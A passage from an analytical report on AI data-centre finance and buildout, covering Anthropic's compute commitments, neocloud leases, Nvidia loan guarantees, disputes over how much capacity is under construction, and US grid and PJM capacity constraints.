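| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion |

The first year's payments are about equal to Anthropic's current annualised revenue of $68 billion. From late 2027 to 2030, the payments average $116 billion a year. If Anthropic still spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need revenue of $200 billion a year to make those payments, about three times today's rate.

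Anthropic owes a large part of this whether or not it uses the computing. That includes at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. In June, its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their use at short notice, Kahn reports. Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign for several years.

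Short contracts are expensive too. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term deals, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term supply, according to its amended prospectus. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, though $2.0 billion of the third quarter's costs was a non-cash charge for matching charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer therefore has to choose between paying too much for flexibility and committing to spend money it may not earn.

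Anthropic has unusually large reserves for that choice. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Even if customers paid nothing, these funds together would cover the scheduled payments into 2029, but not those due in the 2030s.

### Backlogs that depend on a few tenants

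The capacity behind these promises belongs to other companies. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Builders borrow against leases like these.

A backlog of signed contracts is reliable evidence of demand only if the tenants can pay and the builder can deliver. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, whose quarterly losses exceed its revenue. Parekh reports that SB Energy needs $174 billion to build the sites and has not completed any of them.

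The London start-up Nscale depends on Microsoft and Anthropic for about 85% of its contracts. Its $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic allows little relief for supply-chain delays, and Anthropic may be able to end it without paying anything if Nscale delivers late, according to Bryant. In August Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running and planned nearly 500,000. Microsoft has withdrawn as the main tenant of Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not supply power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged.

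Such clauses protect the tenant in a slowdown. If AI demand disappoints while a project is running late, the tenant can use the delay as grounds to leave, whatever its real reason. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or open to termination, which makes this part of the backlog closer to an option than to an order. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. One $34.9 billion commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure its building.

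Tenants can also bear risk. Oracle sent a force majeure notice, a claim for relief because of events outside its control, over a New Mexico project with permit problems. Bryant writes that Oracle still appears to owe the project's financiers some payments even if it can postpone the rent.

CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for shorter periods, which is why some investors compare it to the office company WeWork. It gains if computing prices are high when its customers' contracts end, but it still owes its landlords if prices have fallen. Anthropic has a smaller version of the same problem, because its power contracts sometimes run 20 years while its chip leases run five.

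### Who guarantees the loans

Chip suppliers have begun to back their customers' debts. Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Nvidia began talks about backing the neocloud Firmus after it failed to list its shares, Dina reported in *Huang* (2026). Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, guarantees $29 billion of the about $35 billion that a special-purpose company borrowed to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

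Nvidia's largest known guarantee is for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Nvidia first proposed guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, then cut this to under $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The final limit is $105 billion. The guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If OpenAI left and buildings guaranteed at $100 billion sold for $60 billion, Nvidia would pay lenders the remaining $40 billion.

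Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has said that the guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and orders for computing are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia therefore does not risk paying for a site that is never built. In return for the guarantee, OpenAI will use only Nvidia equipment at the site.

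Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so it could pay the full $105 billion it has guaranteed from less than two quarters of profit. But the buildings would lose their value mainly if demand for AI computing collapsed, and Nvidia's profit would then collapse too, just when lenders needed the guarantee. The guarantee also makes chip orders weaker evidence of demand, because it helped finance some of them.

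### Debt became harder to raise

Lenders grew cautious in autumn 2026. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. At $50 billion per gigawatt, June's borrowing would pay for 2.3 GW and September's for less than half a gigawatt. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, but there were other signs of caution. A CoreWeave bond traded at a yield above 15%, SB Energy postponed its share sale, and Nebius had raised only about a fifth of the money for its 5 GW. The main index of American chip stocks also lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported.

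Raising the required return from 10% to 15% lifts the revenue a gigawatt needs from $12.3 billion to $14.1 billion. Cutting the equipment's life from five years to four lifts it more. The bigger effect is on companies that cannot borrow at all. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without other substantial revenue. He competes with those companies, but the figures above are consistent with his claim. Fewer neocloud projects would prolong the shortage but make a later glut smaller.

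Investors were still funding the best-known AI developers. Anthropic completed its share sale on 20 November, and OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors were therefore more willing to fund AI developers than the data centres they rent, although the developers will pass some of this money to the builders as rent.

### Do hyperscalers pay from profits?

Until 2025 it was largely true that hyperscalers did most of the building and paid for it out of their profits, which is the usual reply to these worries. In their 2025 financial years, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together generated about $555 billion of cash from their operations, more than enough for what they were then building. They plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so their operating cash flow would have to rise by almost a third to cover it, before any dividends or share buybacks.

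The companies had already started to borrow. In the autumn of 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, Alphabet about $25 billion and Amazon $15 billion, a few weeks after Oracle sold $18 billion. Bond buyers were eager, and all of these companies except Oracle can easily afford the interest. Oracle has less cash and depends heavily on OpenAI.

Some of the borrowing does not appear as a hyperscaler's debt. For its Louisiana campus, Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and outside investors supplied about $27 billion. Meta rents the campus for an initial four years and can then renew or leave. This would let it leave during a glut of data-centre capacity, but it has promised to make up part of any fall in the site's value if it does.

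Even with this borrowing, the four would probably survive a glut. Amazon could also slow its spending quickly, because it buys servers only a few months before a site opens. Whether the investment earns its cost is harder to judge. Meta sells little computing to others, so any return from its chips is mixed into its advertising revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed.

### Bankrupt owners and full data centres

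Company accounts are also a poor guide to whether anyone uses the capacity. If the owner of the $50 billion site borrowed 80% of its cost on the same terms as in the formula, the loan payments would be $9.4 billion a year. If rents then fell until the site earned $8 billion a year, only $7.4 billion would remain after electricity, and the owner could not cover the loan payments.

Switching off the computers would save $0.6 billion but lose $8 billion, so they would keep running. A buyer who paid $31.5 billion for the site would earn the full 10% from the same tenants. The original shareholders would lose everything, and the lenders would lose about $8.5 billion of their $40 billion. The owners of fibre networks suffered similar losses on a larger scale. With lower costs, the new owner could then undercut competitors that had paid full price, which would spread the losses to companies that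 had borrowed less.

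## Counting what is being built

Only a finished data centre with power can relieve a shortage or add to a glut, and estimates of how many are on the way vary widely. Haranas (2026), in *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns*, reports that the research firm Synergy counted 45 GW of new American capacity in the pipeline in July 2026, spread over more than 700 sites. A month earlier, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put American requests for large grid connections at more than 1,000 GW. The second figure is much larger because it counts applications, most of which will not lead to a finished data centre.

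### What each kind of count misses

Press announcements are easy to collect, but they cost a developer almost nothing to make. Many also pair a campus's full size with the opening date of its first building. In San Marcos, Texas, the developer Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus, with 50 MW opening in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that listed all 1.2 GW for that year, 24 times the capacity due to open. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW opening in 2026, but satellite images show no construction there. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes the writer Ed Zitron, who says the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found only a third of 241 GW of disclosed projects under active development.

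Building permits and other official filings contain more detail. Epoch AI uses county air-quality records to estimate the size of a Microsoft campus in Maricopa County, Arizona. Such records usually describe the backup generators, which give a rough idea of the power a site will need. But a permit doesn't oblige a developer to build, and in the 1840s Parliament authorised almost twice as much railway as companies built. Developers also file before they have settled the design. One application for Oracle's campus in New Mexico listed 34 gas turbines of two types, "depending on availability for purchase".

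The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as a check that does not depend on what companies disclose. A data centre needs enough cooling to remove the heat from its chips, so analysts can estimate its IT load by counting the chillers, the large cooling machines outside. The images cannot show whether the chips have arrived or the power is on. They also show less when a company converts an existing building, as SpaceX's AI business did with a Memphis warehouse for its Colossus 1 site. Epoch AI's estimate of that site's IT load fell from 340 MW in July 2025 to 268 MW in September and was back at 340 MW in November. Either the owner took machines out for a few weeks or the estimates can be off by about a fifth.

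*How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, by SynMax, which sells satellite data, compares the company's own dates with the reported opening dates of 168 projects totalling 11 GW. It concludes that satellite images predict openings better than permits or press releases do. The test projects averaged 65 MW, while the 886 campuses SynMax tracks average 420 MW, so the result may not hold for the largest sites.

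Chip sales are the hardest of these measures to inflate, because someone has paid for every chip, but they are a poor guide to gigawatts. JPMorgan's estimate of 16.3 million AI chips shipped in 2026 would imply about 35 GW of new sites if every chip drew as much power as a Blackwell. Goldman Sachs's investment estimate for the year implies only 15 GW. The shipments probably include many smaller chips, and the average power per chip is a guess. Some new chips also replace old ones in existing halls, and others wait in storage for electricity, as Microsoft's did in 2025.

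### Requests for grid connections

Grid connection requests exaggerate demand more than any other count because many are duplicates. Texas had 474 GW of requests in August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times its record peak demand of about 85 GW.

Three attempts to separate real requests from speculative ones give similar answers:

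| Requests | Requested | Probably real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large American users, against McKinsey's forecast for 2030 | about 1,080 GW | about 120 GW | 11% |
| Texas data centres in April 2026, as Knuhtsen and colleagues judge them | about 357 GW | about 46 GW | 13% |
| American Electric Power in Ohio, before and after its tariff | 30 GW | 5.64 GW | 19% |

The first row follows from McKinsey's finding that requests are nine times the growth it expects by 2030, and the total agrees with the 1,000 GW that SemiAnalysis reports. Some of those requests are for later years, so the share may be higher than 11%. The Texas row depends on one firm's opinion of which projects are genuine. The Ohio figure is the best evidence of the three because it comes from what developers did when applying became more expensive, but it covers only one utility.

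Even 13% of the Texas requests would be more than half of the state's record peak, so the real demand is still large.

Rules that make speculation expensive seem to deter it better than modest fees do. A Texas law now requires developers to show that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their request. A one-gigawatt site would spend that much on electricity in an hour and a half. Knuhtsen and colleagues think speculative filings slowed after the law, but total requests rose from 410 GW in April to 474 GW in August, when the governor ordered an audit of the queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds no evidence yet that Texas's plan to study requests in batches has helped.

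McKinsey warns that inflated requests can also distort orders for electrical equipment and make it harder for utilities to plan. A utility that treated every request in its queue as real would repeat the planning mistakes of the 1970s.

### Was half of 2026's capacity cancelled?

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, reported that developers had announced 777 data centres larger than 50 MW since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW worldwide. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of that was under construction, and 11 GW had only been announced, although a site usually takes 12–18 months to build. Developers had delayed 26% of the capacity due in 2025. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

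That would leave 8–11 GW opening in 2026. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening in 2025, so even its pessimistic case would make 2026 a record year, as its analyst Olivia Wang acknowledged in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), she said delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

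Sightline's figures do not quite fit together. Building takes at least twelve months, and in late February only ten were left in the year. If developers hadn't started on the 11 GW, almost none of it should have opened in 2026, and about 69% of the planned capacity would have slipped. Sightline's estimate that 30–50% would slip makes sense only if developers could build some sites unusually fast or had begun work that Sightline had not seen.

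News outlets reported different ends of the range. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that about a third of the sites would open late or never, while Axios wrote that up to half could face delays. On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a projection that close to half of the year's American projects would be delayed or cancelled, but its headline presents this as having already happened. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) also grouped delays and cancellations together.

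Postponed capacity, unlike cancelled capacity, can still add to a later glut, so an investor who believed the headlines would have expected a much smaller glut than Sightline's data implied.

Knuhtsen and colleagues answered in June. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival database of data centres. By their count, the top two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, excluding projects by outside developers. They argued that a list of publicly announced projects contains too many huge schemes by inexperienced companies, which are the most likely to run late. They blamed forecasts that AI tools assemble from press releases. Sightline does gather its data with AI software, but its researchers then select from the results. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not show that Sightline made the errors they describe.

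They also argued that most of the 11 GW had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. It can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre. SemiAnalysis treats a project as likely once the developer has at least two of land, a power source and permits, and places more speculative projects in 2028 or later. Using this method, its forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for sites that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they lease.

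A steady forecast is weaker evidence than a list of sites that opened, because it shows only that nothing surprised the forecaster. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count their prediction that the neocloud CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 as a success. In June, six months before that date, the prediction could only be compared with the company's own guidance, which it matched.

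Both companies gain from the argument. In June Sightline renamed itself Currence and launched a data-centre product, and its founders, Zou and Taylor, wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced American capacity would never get built. That claim goes much further than the February estimate about delays, and it gives customers a reason to buy a database that separates real projects from doubtful ones.

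### Who was nearer?

Nobody can total the capacity that opened in 2026 until early 2027, but other analysts have published partial evidence. The investment bank Jefferies found that 12 GW of the 24 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction, The Register reported in June. The 12 GW is more than twice Sightline's figure for the whole world, which supports SemiAnalysis's complaint about the sample, although four months of new construction may explain part of the gap. The Jefferies count also supports Sightline's finding that much of the planned capacity was in doubt, since half of Jefferies's much longer list was not yet under construction. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that Currence was still giving the February figure of 5 GW.

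SynMax's satellite data are harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's calm assessment. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 40% of the American sites due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. They included projects for established companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies denied any delay. Many such delays would not change a year-end total. If openings were spread evenly over the year and every late site were delayed by exactly three months, only the late sites due in the last quarter would miss the year-end count, or about 10% of all sites due that year. The share would be higher if delays were longer or if many sites were due in December.

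Microsoft's outside suppliers were also behind schedule in the autumn. Goldman Sachs estimates that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years may be ready on time, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity*.

The evidence so far suggests that Sightline was roughly right about how often developers miss their announced dates, and that SemiAnalysis was closer on how much construction was under way. SemiAnalysis's measure matters more for supply, because delays to a speculative campus don't affect a forecast that never counted it. None of this evidence supports the headline that half of the capacity had been cancelled.

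Firms can disagree about how much capacity opened even after the year is over. For 2025, Sightline counted nearly 6 GW and Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. Sightline excludes sites of 50 MW or less and anything announced before 2024. A fair test would compare each firm's forecast with openings from its own list.

### A late campus in New Jersey

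Construction of the neocloud Nebius's 300 MW campus in New Jersey has been fast but behind schedule. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 it planned to deliver the first 50 MW building in about four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from the companies' public statements and satellite images.

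| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | around October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | end of 2025 | about 25 MW running by mid-December |

In June DataOne moved the first delivery to August because some equipment had arrived late from suppliers, so the four months became six. In September an executive said the full building was almost ready, but images from that month show only the first chillers going onto the roof, enough for 25 MW. The walls had gone up quickly, but installing and testing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer, and on 15 December the second set of chillers was still not in place.

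At the end of 2025, a count based on announcements would have given 100 MW, four times what was running. Counting the full capacity of buildings whose walls were up would also have given too high a figure. Three-quarters of the capacity DataOne had promised for that year was late, but the first building, of 50 MW, was early by normal standards, taking ten or eleven months in all instead of the usual 12–18. Sightline and SemiAnalysis differ in much the same way, since Sightline measures delays from the dates developers announce and SemiAnalysis replaces those dates with its own.

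More established companies miss dates too. Core Scientific, which builds sites for CoreWeave, planned to deliver 250 MW across several locations by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's campus in Denton, Texas, had only 67 MW of IT load at that point and 131 MW in late February. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia equipment slowed the work. The capacity arrived months late, when customers were already struggling to find chips.

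### What is running and what is going up

Epoch AI keeps an open database of the largest AI sites. It finds them through news, company announcements and earlier research, then uses satellite images, permits and models to estimate their IT load, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Its dates are approximate because new images and filings arrive irregularly. It probably misses less publicised sites, especially outside the United States, because it starts from what people have noticed or announced.

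The largest site running in June 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated IT load of 946 MW. That was about four times the August 2024 record of 237 MW, at a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, grew from 398 MW in June 2025 to 910 MW in March 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to pass one gigawatt in October 2026. Sites outside the United States were much smaller. Epoch AI put a site that ByteDance uses in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW at the end of 2025, about a third of New Carlisle's size at the time, and Google's site at Waltham Cross, near London, at 88 MW in September.

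These are the best figures for individual sites, but they cover only the largest. The most recent count for the whole industry is *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published in October and which finds 60 GW under construction. More than 24 GW of that is at 40 campuses in an advanced stage, all due in 2027, and most of them already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Those campuses alone would nearly match the 25 GW that the investor Brad Gerstner expects the industry to add that year.

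The 40 campuses would have to add an average of 600 MW each in 2027. New Carlisle added 512 MW in nine months, so the pace is possible, but only a few sites have built that fast. The installed equipment makes the estimate more believable than an announcement would. But Nebius had equipment on the roof months before its building was complete, so some of the 40 will probably finish in 2028.

The 60 GW is also far above the spring figure from Sightline's data, which, according to Futurism, showed only about 6.3 GW of the American capacity due in 2027 under construction. New projects have started since then, and SemiAnalysis counts the whole world and all completion dates. Definitions may account for some of the remaining difference. "Under construction" can mean that crews have cleared the land or that they are installing the chillers, and a count may include the whole campus or only the buildings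 where work has started. Cloudburst's site in Texas, where work began on the first 50 MW in November 2025, could be counted as 50 MW or 1,200 MW.

Other evidence points to a lot of real construction. The property firm CBRE reported record building in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, while vacancy fell to 1.4% (Vincent, 2026). In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays and cancellations as real but only part of what was happening.

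If all 60 GW opened at the costs and returns assumed earlier, it would need to earn about $740 billion a year. Builders install the expensive chips last, so most of the construction money is not yet spent, and owners could still hold it back if demand weakened. Their tenants would find it harder to withdraw. Ontiveros and colleagues put the non-cancellable data-centre leases signed in 2026 at just under $1 trillion by mid-October.

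## Electricity: studies of grids, power plants and on-site supply

Developers can build a data centre faster than utilities can connect it. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* that a company can develop a large new site in one to two years, while a new high-voltage line in a rich country takes four to eight years. The wait for enough electricity to run a site, called time to power, therefore often determines when it opens. It is less clear whether electricity also limits how much the industry can build in total, because companies with enough money have other ways to get power.

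### From application to power

A developer first applies to the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site drawing full power, including when a major line or transformer has failed. They must also check how fast the site's demand can change. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, explain that thousands of chips training one model raise and lower their draw together within milliseconds, which can disturb the supply to nearby hospitals and homes. A site that suddenly stops drawing power also causes problems. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has issued an alert that requires action on such losses, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

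If the simulation shows an overload, the utility has to strengthen the grid before the site can draw full power. It designs a substation with transformers to lower the voltage, orders the equipment and builds any new lines. Newkirk and colleagues report multi-year backlogs for transformers and circuit breakers, and a shortage of the special steel used in transformer cores. The grid also needs enough power stations to supply the site, and new gas turbines have the longest waiting lists of all.

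| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Developing a large data centre | 1–2 years |
| Connecting to the grid, by American region | 2.5–5 years |
| Connecting in a crowded European hub | up to 10 years |
| Building a high-voltage line | 4–8 years |
| Getting a new gas turbine | 4–7 years |
| Building an off-grid solar farm with batteries | about 2 years |

Some of these steps overlap, so the slowest usually sets the date. The American connection times are the weakest figures in the table, as they measure how long power stations waited to connect. Newkirk and colleagues used them because they had found no better figures for data centres.

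Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of US projects to take longer than the one to two years that developers count on. The two estimates can both be right, since Burke is comparing projects with developers' optimistic schedules.

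Grid operators are trying to speed up their reviews of new connections. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, proposed in November to study new power stations and large new users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A shorter review helps only where the review is the slowest step, so it would not help a site that is waiting for a transformer.

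### Why the busiest hour matters more than the year

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to match demand from moment to moment, and a grid needs enough of them to meet its highest demand. Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that average demand on the large American grids is only about 53% of the peak. A utility can therefore have spare capacity for most of the year and still be unable to supply another data centre at five o'clock on a hot August afternoon.

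AI data centres add almost as much demand in the hour when the grid is most strained as in any other, because a large training run goes on day and night for months. One gigawatt used around the clock is only about 0.2% of American electricity consumption, but the grid must be able to supply the whole gigawatt in that hour.

It must also have a reserve, because some plants will be broken when demand peaks. PJM wants 20% more generating capacity than its forecast peak, which works out at about 166 GW for the year from June 2028. It also counts each plant only for the output it can rely on in the riskiest hours, on average 78% of what the plant could produce at full power:

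capacity required = peak × (1 + reserve) × reliable share = 166 GW × 1.20 × 0.78 ≈ 156 GW

One more gigawatt of constant demand raises the capacity requirement by 0.94 GW, which takes about 1.2 GW of ordinary power stations to meet. The extra 20% is meant to keep shortages to one event in ten years.

### America's balance to 2030

McKinsey adds up the national position in four numbers. American power stations have about 40 GW of headroom, and companies have committed to build about 100 GW more. Against that, 50–75 GW of old coal and gas plants should close by 2030, and demand should grow by about 120 GW:

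40 + 100 − (50 to 75) − 120 = −30 to −55 GW

The missing 30–55 GW is a small difference between large numbers, so modest changes to the inputs move it a long way.

| Change to McKinsey's inputs | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 30–55 GW short |
| New data centres have a PUE of 1.2 | 11–36 GW short |
| All the old plants stay open | 20 GW spare |
| A fifth of the committed plants are late | 50–75 GW short |
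| Other users need 40 GW more | 70–95 GW short |

Plant retirements are the least certain input, because utilities can choose to delay them. McKinsey reports that utilities are already extending the lives of coal and gas plants and reopening closed ones. It thinks these measures probably won't be enough, but by its own figures, keeping every old plant open would remove the gap.

McKinsey's demand estimate is also uncertain. McKinsey converts 84 GW of new IT load into 120 GW of total power, a ratio of 1.43, although new AI sites should need only 1.1–1.3. The difference may cover losses on power lines or some spare margin. The 120 GW also appears to cover only data centres. McKinsey expects them to account for about 75% of growth in US power demand over the next decade, and if that share held to 2030, other users would add 40 GW.

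The 40 GW of headroom may be too high, because McKinsey measures it against steady demand, and less would be spare in the busiest hours. Old plants are also breaking down more. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports NERC's finding that the energy unavailable from coal plants rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours in 2025 and from gas plants by 19.1 terawatt-hours. Together, these increases equal the output of 6.7 GW of plants running all year. More breakdowns also make it riskier to rely on keeping old plants open.

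Arshad cites a more alarming comparison from the insurance broker Howden, in which power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and American grid capacity only 2% a year. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth used about 1% of capacity, half of what the grid added. If both rates continued, data centres would take all the capacity the grid adds from about 2030, when their share would be 10% to 11%. Even that date is optimistic, because many of the new plants are solar farms, which produce little on winter evenings.

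The national sum also hides large regional differences. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compare the expected demand of six large companies' data centres in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio is close to 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon and below 0.1 in Texas, which they regard as well placed to absorb the demand. They estimated where companies will build by having language models analyse corporate reports, policy documents and news, and left out all smaller builders. Their Texas figure looks much too low. The state's grid operator forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency sites by 2031, according to Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) in *AI for AI*. That is more than a third of the state's record peak.

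### What the grid operators have found

NERC expects American and Canadian peak demand to rise by 24% over ten years, largely because of data centres, Utility Dive reports. NERC put no region at high risk for the summer of 2026, but analysts told Larson (*Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, 2026) that data-centre demand would bring the risk back by 2030. In the central United States, planned generating capacity now exceeds the expected growth in demand, but New York is expected to be short of about 225 MW from 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, 2026).

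The tightest large grid is PJM's, which includes Northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which owners of power stations promise to be available in a future year, and it pays them all by the megawatt. The results come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026):

| Year from June | Price per MW per day | Reserve wanted | Reserve secured | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
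| 2025 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The last three prices are all at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6.8 GW short of its requirement. The previous auction fell about 6.5 GW short, the first time the region as a whole had missed its requirement. PJM (2026) notes that the latest shortfall does not mean blackouts, since PJM would still have a 14.7% reserve, but it would run the grid with more risk.

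Higher prices brought in very little new generation. Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM secured in July came from new plants and upgrades, enough for about half of one large campus. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 and the total value by $13.3 billion, but capacity rose by only 77 MW. The simulation used the offers owners made under the cap, and PJM says it cannot know how they would have bid without one. It also warns that a cap can discourage investment. But the auction took place only 23 months before the year it covered, which is too little time to build a gas plant at any price.

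Crosier and colleagues give another reason why high prices may not lead to enough new power plants. In their model of the Texas market, each new plant lowers the price that all plants earn, including the investor's own, so at some point building more reduces the investor's income even while demand is growing. This is convincing for a company that already owns many power stations. But a newcomer has no existing income to protect, and Mankiw and Whinston showed that such entrants may build too much.

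The model also assumes that ordinary customers cut their electricity use by an implausible amount as prices rise. If nobody builds new plants, its wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in about ten years, and by then ordinary users have given up three-quarters of the electricity they would otherwise want. Real households would cut back far less, so the price would rise faster.

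People disagree about how much of PJM's bill is due to data centres. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes to them $6.3 billion of the July total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame the way PJM models demand and supply, and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival model. Both explanations can be true, because when almost every available plant is already in the auction, a small addition to forecast demand raises the price for everyone, whether it comes from a real data centre or a modelling error.

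Events since July show how much the shortage depends on the forecast. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of 6.8 GW for the autumn, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Utilities in the region then lowered their forecasts for large new users, and analysts at Jefferies think the purchase may shrink to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). By PJM's formula, cutting the forecast peak by 4% would be enough to shrink the shortage by that much. Developers' requests to utilities are also heavily inflated, so the new forecasts could easily change again.

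The long-term risk remains. PJM says data-centre demand in its area could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modelled 2030 and found that, in its worst case, the region would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, against a target of one day in ten years (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). Utilities would refuse or postpone connections long before shortages became that frequent, so the projection is better evidence of late data-centre openings than of household blackouts.

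### Data centres that use less at the peak

If the grid is short of capacity only in its busiest hours, a data centre that cut its use in those hours could connect without any new power stations. Norris and colleagues estimated that American grids could take on about 76 GW of new demand this way, more than McKinsey's entire gap, if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%.

One study took past hourly demand in 22 large grid areas, added the same amount of new demand to every hour, and calculated how much the new users would have to cut their consumption to keep total demand within past peaks. For example, if a grid with a 100 GW peak adds 10 GW of data centres, they can run at full power whenever other demand is below 90 GW. If other demand is above 90 GW for 80 hours a year, by 2.75 GW on average, the data centres give up 220 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would use in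 a year at full power, or 0.25%.

The power cuts would be partial and would together equal 22 hours of complete shutdown. Norris and colleagues found that the cuts would last 1.7 hours on average, so a site with four-hour batteries could get through most of them without stopping any chips.

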